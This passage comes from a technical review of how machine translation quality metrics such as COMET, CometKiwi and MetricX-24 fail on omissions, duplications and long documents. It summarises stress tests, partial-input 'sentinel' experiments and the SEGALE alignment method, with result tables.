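COMET-QE also failed on the TED paragraphs, the summaries or both. The reference-based versions of COMET and Prism are not among the failures.

He et al. explain the BERTScore result. BERTScore combines precision, how much of the candidate's content appears in the reference, with recall, how much of the reference's content appears in the candidate. As they cut more from the end of a summary, recall fell but precision rose, and the two changes cancelled out. Different summaries of one article probably overlap most at the beginning, so a shortened summary keeps the part that matches best. They suggest giving recall more weight or reporting both precision and recall.

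Their explanation for the good WMT results is less convincing. They point out that the two human translations of each sentence are very similar, which makes missing words easy to find. That can't explain why COMET-QE and Prism-QE also passed on WMT, since neither uses a reference. Text length may explain the results instead. A sentence that stops halfway is obviously incomplete, but a paragraph that loses its end may still consist mostly of complete sentences.

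The position test concerns only MAUVE and open-ended writing. He and colleagues replaced ten tokens in each Wikipedia passage with random ones, at the start, in the middle or at the end. The default version of MAUVE, which uses the language model GPT-2, lost 1.3% of its score for errors at the start, 6.5% for those in the middle and 99.4% for those at the end. This version represents each text by the vector of its last token, and GPT-2 attends mostly to nearby tokens. With RoBERTa instead, the score fell by about 90% or more for all three positions. The result doesn't carry over to COMET, which averages the vectors of all the tokens, but it shows that a small design choice can make a metric insensitive to most of a text.

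Three further tests apply directly to translation. In the first, the candidate was a copy of the source. COMET-QE scored the untranslated German higher (0.126) than the human English translation (0.114), and it also scored the copy higher on the Chinese TED paragraphs. With a reference, COMET's score fell from 0.531 to −0.079. In the second test, the researchers repeatedly appended the last four words. BLEURT's score correctly dropped from 0.716 to 0.666 after ten repetitions, but rose to 0.689 after thirty.

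In the third test, a language model replaced words one at a time with plausible alternatives, so that the sentence stayed fluent while its meaning drifted. *A security service monitors the curfew* became *The security force enforced the laws*, and COMET-QE's score rose by about 3%. This was the only one of the researchers' fluency and consistency tests that any metric failed on the WMT sentences.

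BLEU passed all of He and colleagues' translation tests, yet ordered only 78.7% of the DEMETR pairs correctly. Those tests use an average over 1,000 sentences, which can fall even if many individual scores stay the same. For DEMETR, Karpinska and colleagues score each pair separately and give no credit for ties, which BLEU often produces when the missing word wasn't in the reference. He and colleagues warn against reading their results as a recommendation for BLEU, since neural metrics agree better with human ratings.

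### Building damaged examples for MetricX-24

Such defects are rare in the training data of learned metrics, so an obvious remedy is to add some. Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) did this for Google's metric in *MetricX-24*. They conclude that learned metrics can't reliably detect omission, duplication, missing punctuation, or fluent but unrelated translations. The training data for the previous version, MetricX-23, included only two kinds of artificial examples, empty candidates and copies of the reference. Its developers had tested it on DEMETR, which lacks several of the failures they wanted to fix.

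For the new version, they altered WMT data from 2015 to 2022, which covers 49 language pairs. They sampled 500 examples for each language pair, except for missing punctuation, where they took 250 examples for each of 11 closing marks. They assigned each kind of artificial example an MQM score from 0 (perfect) to 25 (worst) as a training label.

| Kind of example | How they made it | Label |
|---|---|---|
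| Empty candidate | Empty string | 25 |
| Gibberish | Random words in the target language, about as many as in the reference | 25 |
| Unrelated translation | Another reference of similar length in the same language | 25 |
| Omission | Candidate minus one sentence or, if it has only one, minus the last 20–80% of its words | 5 to 25 |
| Duplication | Whole candidate twice in a row | 25 |
| Missing punctuation | Reference without its closing mark | 1 |
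| Copy of the reference | Reference itself | 0 |

In one omission example, a Czech sentence reports that sanctions on Iran have had a harsh effect on its economy. The shortened candidate ends after mentioning the sanctions, and its label is 12.75. The label presumably rises with the amount of missing text. For duplication, one of the paper's examples has a label of 15 instead of 25. This inconsistency did not affect the final model, because Juraska and colleagues left duplication out of training when they found that the model learned to recognise it anyway.

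The last row adds balance, because the other artificial examples are almost all bad. The model also doesn't reliably learn from WMT data alone that a candidate identical to the reference deserves a high score.

MetricX-24 is trained in two stages, first on DA ratings and then mainly on MQM ratings. The developers added one artificial example of each kind for every 100 real ones in the first stage, but only one for every 5,000 in the second. The second stage has 8,000 steps of 256 examples, or about two million in total, so it includes only about 400 artificial examples of each kind.

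### Accuracy before and after

The test set contains new pairs that Juraska and colleagues built in the same way from 2023 WMT data. They scored these with MetricX-23, the finished MetricX-24 and several versions of the new model that had only some of its features. The fairest comparison is between the finished model and a version that differs only in being trained without artificial examples. Both use the 13-billion-parameter mT5 network and a mixture of DA and MQM ratings in the second stage of training. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

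| Defect | MetricX-23, with reference | MetricX-24 without artificial examples, with reference | MetricX-24, with reference | MetricX-23, no reference | MetricX-24 without artificial examples, no reference | MetricX-24, no reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty candidate | 100.0 | 53.6 | 97.3 | 100.0 | 66.1 | 93.7 |
| Gibberish | 100.0 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| Unrelated translation | 88.1 | 92.1 | 98.7 | 96.4 | 95.3 | 99.4 |
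| Omission | 57.8 | 82.3 | 96.3 | 63.3 | 93.5 | 97.3 |
| Duplication | 38.1 | 99.6 | 99.4 | 88.3 | 97.9 | 98.1 |
| Missing punctuation | 66.0 | 85.6 | 82.4 | 69.9 | 73.9 | 69.3 |
| Copy of the reference | 94.0 | 72.9 | 75.1 | 63.0 | 62.6 | 64.1 |

The need for artificial examples is clearest for empty candidates. When trained without these examples and given a reference, the new model ranked an empty line below a real translation only 53.6% of the time, close to chance. Adding them raised this to 97.3%. MetricX-23, which was trained on empty candidates, ranked every pair correctly.

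For omission, the artificial examples raised accuracy from 82.3% to 96.3% with a reference and from 93.5% to 97.3% without one. But MetricX-23 had scored only 57.8% and 63.3%, so other changes account for a large part of the progress. One was keeping some DA ratings in the second stage. In the new model, these ratings alone raised accuracy on omission from 68.8% to 82.3% with a reference and from 81.3% to 93.5% without one. They also solved most of the duplication problem. Ordinary human ratings evidently contain useful information about such defects, and a model fine-tuned only on MQM data uses less of it.

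MetricX-23 caught fewer omissions and duplications with a reference than without one. The gap was much wider for duplications, of which it caught 38.1% with a reference and 88.3% without. With a reference, it usually scored the doubled text above the single version. Juraska and colleagues don't explain this. Perhaps the score depended mainly on whether the candidate contained the reference's content, since a doubled translation contains all of it.

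Two rows didn't improve much, partly because of the design. Missing punctuation got slightly worse, and Juraska and colleagues suspect their labels were the cause. They assumed every reference was perfect and gave it a score of 1 once its closing mark was removed. But many references are flawed, so some examples had labels that were too good, which taught the model the opposite of what they intended. The last row also depends on the reference being better than the machine translation. If it isn't, a metric that prefers the machine translation may be right. DEMETR has an extreme case of the same problem, with Prism-QE scoring the human reference above Google's translation in only 14.3% of pairs.

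### The cost in agreement with human ratings

Training on artificial examples could make a metric worse at scoring ordinary translations, for instance by tuning it to gross errors. Juraska and colleagues checked this on translations with MQM ratings. The table shows how accurately, in per cent, the same two versions of MetricX-24 rank different translations of the same segment.

| Language pair | With reference: without / with artificial examples | No reference: without / with artificial examples |
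|---|---|---|
| English–German | 60.75 / 61.11 | 59.18 / 59.52 |
| Chinese–English | 54.89 / 55.00 | 54.08 / 54.15 |
| English–Chinese | 57.65 / 57.02 | 56.14 / 55.94 |

The largest loss is 0.63 points, and four of the six figures rise. When the metric ranks whole systems using a reference, agreement stays the same or improves. Without a reference, it falls by 1.3 to 1.9 points for these three language pairs, but such figures are coarse. One wrongly ranked pair of systems out of 66 would account for the English–German fall from 100% to 98.48%. Juraska and colleagues trained each version only once, so they can't separate small effects from chance. The extra examples probably reduce agreement only slightly, if at all.

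If real omissions were common in these test sets and the metric had become better at finding them, agreement should have improved. It stayed flat, so either real omissions are too rare there to affect the figures, or the metric's progress on artificial omissions doesn't extend to real ones. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities.

### From artificial damage to real errors

He et al. concede that artificial errors cover real ones poorly. A failed test is still informative, because if COMET-QE can't distinguish a translation from an unrelated sentence in a clean comparison, we shouldn't expect it to do so in a messy one. A passed test supports a weaker conclusion, as MetricX-24 illustrates.

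A metric can rank most pairs correctly and still score broken translations too high. MetricX-24 ranks an empty candidate below the corresponding translation in more than 93% of pairs, yet its scores for empty candidates in the 2024 challenge set were middling to high. Both results can hold because each pair tests only whether the empty candidate scores lower than one particular translation.

The training and test examples are also made the same way. Without its last six words, the Graz translation reads *The train to Graz leaves at nine today,* with a comma at the end. A metric can recognise this as damaged from the English alone. A real system is more likely to write the complete sentence *The train to Graz leaves at nine today.* Only the source or a reference then shows that the dining car is missing. The absent full stop can't be the only cue, since MetricX-24 without a reference catches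 only 69.3% of missing closing marks. But it could still be relying largely on broken grammar, as COMET-QE seems to have done. The test also puts truncated sentences and missing whole sentences into one category, so its 97.3% covers both together.

Hallucinations allow a more direct comparison because researchers have tested both artificial and real ones. CometKiwi scored random sentences far below real translations, which suggests that text unrelated to the source is easy to detect. But a larger CometKiwi got about one in six comparisons wrong on real hallucinations that had no connection to the source. These were compared with translations that had faults of their own, whereas a minimal pair compares a damaged translation with its undamaged version. A system choosing among candidates may have to compare a smooth translation that lacks a clause with a complete but clumsy one. The accuracy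 figures for MetricX-24 don't show which of these it would score higher.

DA ratings improved MetricX-24's accuracy on omission and duplication, and those ratings came from people judging real translations. This is some evidence that the artificial tests measure something related to real quality. But the tests cover only the defects that the developers thought of, and a language model trained to maximise MetricX-24's score can still learn to produce others.

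MetricX-25 replaced mT5 with a Gemma 3 network of about the same size, but it still gives empty candidates middling scores.

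## How far a score can be predicted without the source

COMET-QE could hardly distinguish a correct translation from an unrelated one, but it still detected most damage that made a sentence ungrammatical. Much of a QE metric's agreement with human raters may therefore come from how well a translation reads, and only part of it from comparing the translation with the source.

A partial-input test measures how well scores can be predicted when part of the input is withheld. Researchers train one predictor on the source and candidate translation together, another on the candidate alone and a third on the source alone, then check how well each agrees with human judgements. With only the candidate, a predictor can assess fluency (how natural and grammatical the text is) but not adequacy (how well it conveys the source). With only the source, it can at best estimate how hard the sentence is to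 translate. If a partial predictor does almost as well as the full one, the full one's good agreement with human judgements on that data is not evidence that it compares the two texts.

### Half the input, most of the correlation

Sun, Guzmán and Specia (2020), in *Are we Estimating or Guesstimating Translation Quality?*, ran this test on eight data sets from WMT's 2018 and 2019 QE competitions. Each data set had about 10,000 to 33,000 training examples, and the sentences came from technical and life-science texts. The label was HTER, which measures how much editing a professional translator needed to correct the translation, from 0 for none to 1 for a complete rewrite.

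The predictor was multilingual BERT, an encoder of the same general kind as CometKiwi's, with a small network on top. Sun and colleagues trained it five times for each type of input and averaged the Pearson correlations between its predictions and the labels. A Pearson correlation is 1 when two sets of numbers rise together along a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation.

| Data set | Type of translation system | Correlation with both texts | Share kept with source only | Share kept with translation only |
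|---|---|---|---|---|
| German–English, 2018 | statistical | 0.697 | 62.0% | 81.2% |
| English–Czech, 2018 | statistical | 0.609 | 88.2% | 96.1% |
| English–German, 2018 | neural | 0.456 | 92.5% | 88.4% |
| English–German, 2018 | statistical | 0.597 | 71.2% | 100.3% |
| English–Latvian, 2018 | neural | 0.621 | 68.8% | 77.3% |
| English–Latvian, 2018 | statistical | 0.509 | 82.5% | 93.9% |
| English–German, 2019 | neural | 0.423 | 94.6% | 90.5% |
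| English–Russian, 2019 | neural | 0.439 | 75.2% | 95.9% |

On five of the eight data sets, a predictor given only the translation reached at least 90% of the full correlation. A predictor given only the source reached correlations between 0.33 and 0.54, even though it would give a perfect translation and an empty line the same score.

This is partly due to the data. About 37% of the English–German translations contained a double quotation mark, and 74% of those needed almost no editing. Many came from software manuals with sentences like "Click X to go to Y", which are easy to translate and easy to recognise in either language. Bad translations were also scarce. In the 2019 English–German test set, 15.8% of translations had an HTER above 0.3, and the full predictor gave a value that high to only 14.5% of these.

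Sun and colleagues then shuffled the source sentences, so that each candidate had the wrong source, and changed the labels to 1. The full predictor's correlations fell to between −0.036 and 0.047. A correlation is undefined if every label is 1, so the test presumably also included some correct pairs, though the paper doesn't mention any. Sun and colleagues conclude that their predictors measured the complexity of the source and the fluency of the translation, but not whether the translation matched the source.

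HTER probably made the problem worse, since it counts edits rather than lost meaning. In one English–Chinese example, a ship's figurehead was translated as a statue. Correcting this takes one edit, but human raters gave the translation 24 out of 100. Sun and colleagues therefore built a new data set, MLQE, with direct assessments of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences in each of six language pairs. They chose pairs with different amounts of training data to get a wider range of translation quality, but left the partial-input test on MLQE for future work. CometKiwi's training data include an extended version of MLQE, so the percentages in the table don't apply to CometKiwi.

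### Metrics that lack information on purpose

In *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024) applied partial-input tests to the WMT metrics competition. They trained three "sentinel" metrics that should do badly in any fair comparison. Sentinel-cand receives only the candidate, sentinel-src only the source and sentinel-ref only the reference. All three use the XLM-RoBERTa encoder and are trained on human ratings much as COMET is, first on DA and then on MQM.

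Sentinel-cand did far better than a metric that uses neither the source nor a reference should. On the 2023 competition's segment-level measures it averaged 0.626, just behind CometKiwi at 0.632 and just ahead of COMET at 0.622, although COMET uses both. BLEU averaged 0.533.

Perrella and colleagues attribute part of this success to how WMT calculated agreement that year, pooling the translations of all source sentences. Suppose three systems translate the sentence about the train to Graz with 0, 1 and 2 points of MQM errors, and a difficult legal clause with 5, 8 and 10 points. A source-only metric predicts 1 point for every translation of the train sentence and 7 for every translation of the clause. Its predictions have a correlation of 0.91 with the human ratings across the six translations, but it can't identify the best translation of either sentence. Comparing only translations of the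 same source removes this advantage.

The effect was large in Chinese–English. The table ranks the metrics by Pearson correlation, and metrics in the same statistical group share a rank.

| Metric | All translations pooled | Same source only |
|---|---|---|
| xCOMET (ensemble) | 1 | 2 |
| Sentinel-cand | 3 | 11 |
| Sentinel-src | 4 | 14 |
| CometKiwi | 7 | 3 |
| GEMBA-MQM | 7 | 1 |
| COMET | 9 | 4 |
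| BLEU | 19 | 11 |

When the task was to choose between translations of one sentence, CometKiwi rose from 7th to 3rd, while sentinel-cand, which takes only the candidate translation as input, fell from 3rd to 11th. CometKiwi clearly had information that sentinel-cand lacked. GEMBA-MQM, which prompts GPT-4 and was never fitted to human ratings, rose to first.

The scores of the best metrics in the pooled ranking, xCOMET and MetricX-23, with and without references, correlated more strongly with those of sentinel-src (0.69 to 0.75) than with the human ratings (0.63 to 0.65). Perrella and colleagues take this as a sign that these metrics may rely on the same shortcuts. Some correlation with sentinel-src is legitimate, however, because hard sentences get worse translations on average. Perrella and colleagues also acknowledge that the metrics share much of their training data and design with the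 sentinels. In addition, noise in the human ratings lowers any correlation with them.

Estimating translation difficulty can be useful in itself. According to *Hindsight Quality Prediction Experiments in Multi-Candidate Human-Post-Edited Machine Translation* (2026), early source-only predictors aimed to do this using features such as sentence length, ambiguous words and complex syntax. In 2025, WMT used a newer source-only model to pick difficult test sentences.

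### Sentinel-cand against CometKiwi

By 2024, WMT's segment-level evaluation compared only translations of the same source, so estimating difficulty no longer helped a metric there. Even so, *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?* (Freitag, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) reports overall scores of 0.650 for sentinel-cand and 0.640 for CometKiwi, and places both in the same rank group. The overall score averages six results: for each of three language pairs, one for ranking systems and one for ranking segments.

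| Task | Sentinel-cand | CometKiwi | MetricX-24, no reference | Sentinel-src |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, systems | 0.822 | 0.732 | 0.878 | 0.406 |
| English–German, segments | 0.517 | 0.467 | 0.526 | 0.429 |
| English–Spanish, systems | 0.785 | 0.693 | 0.789 | 0.580 |
| English–Spanish, segments | 0.683 | 0.684 | 0.685 | 0.680 |
| Japanese–Chinese, systems | 0.610 | 0.776 | 0.875 | 0.546 |
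| Japanese–Chinese, segments | 0.481 | 0.490 | 0.530 | 0.435 |
| Average | 0.650 | 0.640 | 0.714 | 0.513 |

Sentinel-cand and CometKiwi have close averages, but Sentinel-cand was better at ranking the English–German and English–Spanish systems, and CometKiwi was much better at ranking the Japanese–Chinese ones.

The segment results should be compared with the accuracy of Sentinel-src rather than with zero. Sentinel-src gives every translation of a source the same score, so it predicts a tie for every pair, and its accuracy is the share of pairs that the human raters tied. For English–Spanish this share was 68.0%, and no metric in the competition got above 68.9%, so the results for that language pair can hardly distinguish a good metric from a bad one.

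The comparison also does not measure how much the source contributes to CometKiwi's scores. The public CometKiwi model learned only from DA-type ratings, with WMT data from 2017 to 2019. Sentinel-cand also learned from more recent ratings and from MQM ratings, the kind WMT used for the test. English–German, the only pair where sentinel-cand led on segments, was also the only one of the three with past MQM data. The two metrics also use different encoders. A fair test would train CometKiwi's network twice on the same ratings, once with the source and once without.

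Sentinel-cand's rank also depends on how agreement on segments is measured. In *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025), which compares such measures, its rank on WMT24 data ranges from 6th to 16th. The paper treats a low rank for the sentinels as a sign that a measure works properly.

Sentinel-cand stayed ahead of CometKiwi in 2025. Lavie and colleagues report that sentinel-cand averaged 0.533 and CometKiwi 0.505 on the 14 language pairs with references, and 0.542 and 0.501 on the two pairs without. They observe that the sentinels ranked low, as intended, but CometKiwi ranked below sentinel-cand. Most of the gap came from ranking systems, since the two metrics differed by at most 0.01 on segments.

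In a follow-up, Lavie and colleagues removed translation systems that their developers might have tuned to automatic metrics. For the pairs with references, sentinel-cand's result for ranking systems rose from 0.572 to 0.684, the largest gain of any metric, while CometKiwi's rose only from 0.526 to 0.551. Perhaps tuning to learned metrics produces text that is more fluent than accurate, which a candidate-only metric would overrate. But the removed systems may also have differed in other ways.

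### What the same level of agreement can hide

Sentinel-cand can detect an omission only through its effect on the text. The candidate *The train leaves at nine today, but the dining car remains closed* is a complete translation if the German sentence doesn't mention Graz, but contains an omission if the German includes *nach Graz* ("to Graz"). Sentinel-cand must give it the same score in both cases. If a translation that includes "to Graz" reads equally well, sentinel-cand has no basis for scoring it higher, and if it reads slightly worse, sentinel-cand will tend to score the version with the omission higher.

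It doesn't follow that CometKiwi behaves this way. Suppose a test has 50 pairs that differ in fluency and 50 that differ in completeness. One metric orders 45 of the fluency pairs correctly but only 25 of the completeness pairs, which is chance. Another orders 35 of each correctly. Both have an accuracy of 70%, but only the second detects omissions better than chance. Moghe, Fazla and colleagues (2025) point out in *Machine Translation Meta Evaluation through Translation Accuracy Challenge Sets* that averages over large test sets don't reveal such strengths and weaknesses.

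The distinction is even harder to draw in WMT's data because most of the competing systems are good. In 2024, Freitag and colleagues excluded one system as an outlier before calculating agreement. Its English–German translations averaged 13.46 points of MQM errors, while no other system exceeded 5.07.

CometKiwi's low scores for random sentences are direct evidence that it uses the source. A metric that measured only fluency would have scored those sentences highly, since they were human translations.

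Evidence from real failures is less clear. Lavie and colleagues tested how well metrics detect catastrophic translations, defined as those rated below 10 out of 100. They used F1, which falls when a metric misses bad translations or flags acceptable ones. For English–Serbian, CometKiwi reached 55% and sentinel-cand 32%, while a second human rater reached 86%. But CometKiwi led sentinel-cand by only four points for Egyptian Arabic and Bhojpuri, and the two tied for Icelandic. A frequent fault in the Serbian output was Latin script where the user wanted Cyrillic. CometKiwi's input doesn't specify which script the user wanted, so its lead in Serbian may have little to do with comparing the meanings of the source and translation.

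A stricter test would use two sources and two candidates. Let A be the German sentence with *nach Graz* and B the same sentence without it. Let a and b be the matching English translations, and let f be the metric's score. The metric passes if it prefers a for source A and b for source B. A candidate-only metric can't pass, because it prefers the same translation both times. The size of the effect is

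D = [f(A, a) − f(A, b)] − [f(B, a) − f(B, b)]

Suppose the scores are 0.86 and 0.84 with source A, and 0.83 and 0.87 with source B. Then D = 0.02 − (−0.04) = 0.06. D is exactly 0 for a metric that uses only the candidate or only the source. It is also 0 for a metric that scores the source's difficulty and the candidate's fluency separately and adds the results. Such a metric could agree well with human ratings even though it never compares the source with the candidate. Shuffling the sources also tests whether a metric compares the two texts, but more crudely, since a metric can detect that two sentences have different topics and still fail to detect a missing phrase.

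### Attempts to reduce the reliance on fluency

WMT compares translations of the same source, so a metric gains no advantage from estimating how difficult the source is. But it can still score a fluent translation above a clumsy one because of its fluency rather than its accuracy. Reducing this reliance on fluency requires different training. MetricX-24's artificial examples include unrelated translations, which help because they are fluent but have the worst label. The artificial omissions are less suitable because many have broken grammar, which a metric can detect without the source.

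The developers of bright-qe, a 2024 entry that scores translations without references, first trained it with references and then gradually reduced their weight so that the model would depend more on matching the candidate to the source. According to Freitag and colleagues, bright-qe scored 0.681 overall, above both CometKiwi and sentinel-cand. They don't report a version trained without this step, so its contribution is unknown.

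Developers could also turn the test with two sources into training data. The same shortened candidate would appear once with source B and an error label of 0, and once with source A and a label of 5. A predictor that uses only the candidate must give both examples the same score, and the score that minimizes squared error is 2.5. This leaves a squared error of 6.25 on each example, which further training can reduce only if the predictor compares the candidate with the source.

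## Missing sentences and input limits in long documents

Language models now translate whole pages at once, and their translations can stop partway, skip the opening or lose sentences in the middle. A metric can fail to detect such a gap either because its input limit cuts off the text that would reveal it, or because its score hardly changes even when it receives all the text.

### What the input cut-off removes

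Suppose a source has 300 tokens, its complete translation has 330, and the metric accepts 512 tokens for both together. Not counting a few special markers, the pair has 630 tokens, 118 over the limit. Which tokens are lost depends on the order of the texts and how the software cuts them. The table compares the complete translation with one that stops after 212 tokens.

| Order and rule | Input for the complete translation | Input for the truncated translation |
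|---|---|---|
| Source first, excess dropped from the end | 300 source, 212 translation | 300 source, 212 translation |
| Translation first, excess dropped from the end | 330 translation, 182 source | 212 translation, 300 source |
| Longer text trimmed until the pair fits | 256 source, 256 translation | 300 source, 212 translation |
| Separate limit of 512 for each text | 300 source, 330 translation | 300 source, 212 translation |

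If the source comes first, the two inputs are practically identical, so the metric has to give both translations the same score, although one lacks more than a third of the text. If the translation comes first, the input for the complete translation is missing the end of the source, so the translation's last sentences look like additions. The truncated translation fits entirely, so the metric could detect that it is unfinished, but could also score it above the complete one. Trimming the longer text leaves two halves that end at roughly the same point. The complete translation may then get a normal score, but any translation cut off after at least 256 tokens will get the same score, because trimming produces the same input.

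A copy of MetricX-24's code on Hugging Face joins the source, the candidate and any reference, in that order, and cuts the result at a maximum length. It also removes the end-of-text marker, so the input doesn't show whether the candidate ended there or the software cut it. With the usual limit of 1,536 tokens, a 900-token source leaves room for only 636 tokens of a 990-token translation. If the user supplied a reference, the cut removes all of it, and the metric scores the translation without it. MetricX-23 put the candidate first, so the same cut would shorten the reference or the source instead.

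COMET behaves differently because it encodes each text separately. It accepts 512 tokens for each (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2025, *Extending Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation to Book-Length Documents*), so both texts in the example fit. If they were twice as long, COMET would cut off the last 88 tokens of the source and the last 148 of the translation. The remaining parts would still cover mostly the same content, so the complete translation wouldn't look wrong. But a translation that stopped after 512 tokens would get the same score.

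*Quality Estimation Reranking for Document-Level Translation* (Mrozinski, Kang and colleagues, 2025) gives CometKiwi's joint limit as 512 tokens, the same as in the example. The limit alone doesn't determine which text loses its end, but the paper's results on long documents give some indication.

### Missing sentences within the limit

A higher limit helps only if the metric reacts to missing sentences. Wang and colleagues tested this for MetricX-24 on 2024 WMT data in English–German, English–Spanish and Japanese–Chinese. They joined the sentences of each document into one text and excluded cases where the source and translation together exceeded 1,024 tokens, which is well below the limit. They created omissions by deleting one or two sentences from the translation, and additions by deleting one or two sentences from the source and reference, so that the translation had extra content.

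They then measured Kendall's tau between the metric's scores and human scores. Nobody had rated the damaged documents, so they counted each missing or added sentence as 25 points of MQM errors, the worst possible score, and averaged it with the real ratings of the other sentences. For example, if a translation of ten sentences with 1 point of errors each loses one sentence, its average becomes (9 × 1 + 25) / 10 = 3.4, and it should rank below a complete translation with an average of 2. A metric whose prediction rises only from 1 to 1.5 still ranks the incomplete translation higher, which lowers tau.

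Wang and colleagues conclude from the resulting correlations that MetricX-24 has limited sensitivity to missing and added sentences, with or without a reference. They deleted no more than two sentences because deleting more would have left too few documents for a reliable tau.

This seems to contradict the 97.3% accuracy on artificial omissions that Juraska and colleagues reported for MetricX-24 without a reference. But their test would count even the rise from 1 to 1.5 as a success. One sentence is also a smaller share of a document than of a single segment. Model size may matter too. Of the three sizes listed in Google's *MetricX-24 (XXL)* model card, Juraska and colleagues got their result with the largest, and Wang and colleagues, at least in their later experiments, used the smallest.

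Length alone is probably not the problem. Wang and colleagues cite Deutsch and colleagues, who found little benefit in training metrics on paragraphs instead of sentences. Every sentence in those paragraphs had a counterpart in the translation, so that work did not cover translations with missing sentences.

### Finding the gaps before scoring

As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose SEGALE, which looks for missing sentences before the metric scores anything. A standard program first splits the source and the translation into sentences. An alignment program called Vecalign then turns the sentences into vectors and searches for the way to match them in order with the lowest total penalty. It can match a long sentence with several short ones or leave a sentence unmatched for a fixed penalty, called the skip cost.

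If the penalty for skipping a sentence is too high, the program matches untranslated source sentences with unrelated text, and if it is too low, the program leaves translated sentences unmatched. SEGALE starts with a high penalty and lowers it in small steps. When more than 15% of sentences are unmatched, or the remaining matches are suspiciously close, it goes back one step and keeps that result. To make the vectors more useful for this purpose, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model that produces them on about 130,000 examples. The wrong answers in these examples were translations in which one of two sentences was missing or replaced by a nearby one.

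Finally, the metric scores each matched pair, and every unmatched sentence gets the worst possible score (0 for COMET, 25 for MetricX). The document's score is the average. If nine of ten sentences score 0.85 and the tenth has no translation, the result is (9 × 0.85 + 0) / 10 = 0.765. SEGALE also reports the share of unmatched sentences, here 10%. The metric receives only a few sentences at a time, so the text rarely exceeds its input limit.

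To test SEGALE, Wang and colleagues deleted a random 10% of sentences, either from the translations or from the sources and references. They compared SEGALE with the correct alignment, which they knew from the data set, and with mwerSegmenter, an older tool that divides a translation so that its words match the reference sentences as closely as possible. The table gives Kendall's tau, averaged over the three language pairs.

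| Test set | Alignment | COMET | CometKiwi | MetricX-24, with reference | MetricX-24, no reference | Unmatched sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | correct | 0.311 | 0.280 | 0.309 | 0.268 | 0% |
| Undamaged | SEGALE | 0.309 | 0.277 | 0.307 | 0.263 | 0.7% |
| Undamaged | mwerSegmenter | 0.287 | 0.255 | 0.280 | 0.236 | 0% |
| Omissions | correct | 0.352 | 0.317 | 0.310 | 0.283 | 10% |
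| Omissions | SEGALE | 0.349 | 0.330 | 0.327 | 0.285 | 5.8% |
| Omissions | mwerSegmenter | 0.218 | 0.190 | 0.177 | 0.144 | 2.1% |
| Additions | correct | 0.385 | 0.355 | 0.360 | 0.300 | 10% |
| Additions | SEGALE | 0.353 | 0.337 | 0.350 | 0.308 | 11.2% |
| Additions | mwerSegmenter | 0.351 | 0.321 | 0.325 | 0.273 | 0% |

SEGALE stays close to the correct alignment throughout, but mwerSegmenter does badly on omissions. The version tested couldn't leave a reference sentence without a translation, so it filled the gap with pieces of neighbouring sentences, which distorted those sentences' scores too. The effect was largest in English–German, where COMET's tau was 0.120 with mwerSegmenter and 0.338 with SEGALE. In Japanese–Chinese the two were much closer, at 0.342 and 0.360.

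These correlations don't show how readers would judge the gaps. Wang and colleagues built a 25-point penalty into the human scores, and SEGALE applies the equivalent penalty to each unmatched sentence, so detecting a gap is enough to agree with the "human" score. This probably explains why COMET with the correct alignment has a higher tau on documents with omissions (0.352) than on undamaged ones (0.311).

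SEGALE also left only 5.8% of sentences unmatched when 10% were missing, so it overlooked roughly four gaps in ten. If a sentence is missing only a clause, SEGALE still matches it, and the metric has to detect the loss. The test also doesn't cover a translation that lacks its entire second half. A large share of unmatched sentences would be correct in that case, but SEGALE's search treats anything above 15% as a sign of error.

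Wang and colleagues also used SEGALE on real translations. Seven open language models from 2024 translated a Chinese book into English in pieces of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. For most models, quality fell sharply at 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, and missing or added sentences accounted for much of the decline. At 4,000 tokens, EuroLLM-9B wrote an English summary instead of a translation. Qwen2.5-72B was much steadier and improved slightly up to 4,000 tokens. One book is too little to rank the models, but the test shows that large omissions also occur in real translations, not only when researchers delete sentences.

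### Choosing among long candidates

If a QE metric overlooks missing text during reranking, the user may get an incomplete translation. Mrozinski and colleagues tested reranking on paragraphs and whole documents from WMT 2023, in both directions between English and Japanese. The average source had 138 tokens. Three translation systems each produced 32 candidates, a QE metric picked one, and reference-based metrics scored the choice.

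One of the QE metrics, SLIDE, runs CometKiwi on windows of seven sentences and averages the results. Choosing from 32 candidates with SLIDE raised the BLEURT score by 5.09 points on average. Choosing with GEMBA-DA, which prompts a language model for a score from 0 to 100, raised it by 4.30.

The benefit was stable up to 256 source tokens and then declined rapidly. For sources of 512 to 1,024 tokens, the gain was 2.34 points with SLIDE and 1.40 with GEMBA-DA, and reranking with most of the other QE metrics was also still better than no reranking. Mrozinski and colleagues attribute the decline to the joint limit of 512 tokens, which a source of 256 tokens and a translation of the same length would just fill.

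However, BLEURT and COMET-22, two of the three metrics used to judge the chosen translations, also have a 512-token input limit, so part of the decline may come from the judging. For the same reason, a good BLEURT score for a long document doesn't show that the chosen translation was complete.

These results also suggest that CometKiwi's software puts the candidate first or trims both texts when the input is too long. On long documents, CometKiwi did only slightly worse than SLIDE, so it apparently still improved the choice. It couldn't have done so if the software put the source first and cut the excess from the end. A source of more than 512 tokens would then leave no room for the candidate, so all 32 candidates would get the same score and the choice would be random.

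Scoring sentence by sentence avoids the input limit, but it worked less well than scoring whole documents. Mrozinski and colleagues paired source and translated sentences in order, repeating the last sentence of the shorter text if the two had different numbers of sentences. Output from ALMA-7B, one of the translation systems, scored 47.4 on GEMBA-DA without reranking, 55.6 when reranked using CometKiwi on sentence pairs, and 58.2 when reranked using CometKiwi on whole documents.

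A weakness of such pairing is that the number of wrong pairs depends on which sentence is missing. Suppose the source has five sentences and the candidate skips the first. Each of the first four source sentences is then paired with the translation of the next one, and only the fifth is paired with its own. If the candidate skips the last sentence instead, only the fifth pair is wrong. An aligner like SEGALE's is meant to prevent these mismatches.

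Prompted metrics can also overrate a broken translation if they list too few of its errors. EAPrompt asks a language model to list the errors in a translation and weights major errors eight times as heavily as minor ones. Mrozinski and colleagues noticed that the model may list a single major error for a nonsensical translation but more errors for one that is flawed but understandable. A translation that stops halfway could score too high for the same reason. When EAPrompt chose among 32 candidates from ALMA-7B, the COMET-22 score was 71.3, compared with 72.6 without reranking. Adding a category for critical errors, with a weight of 100, raised it only to 71.9.

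### Very low scores for whole documents

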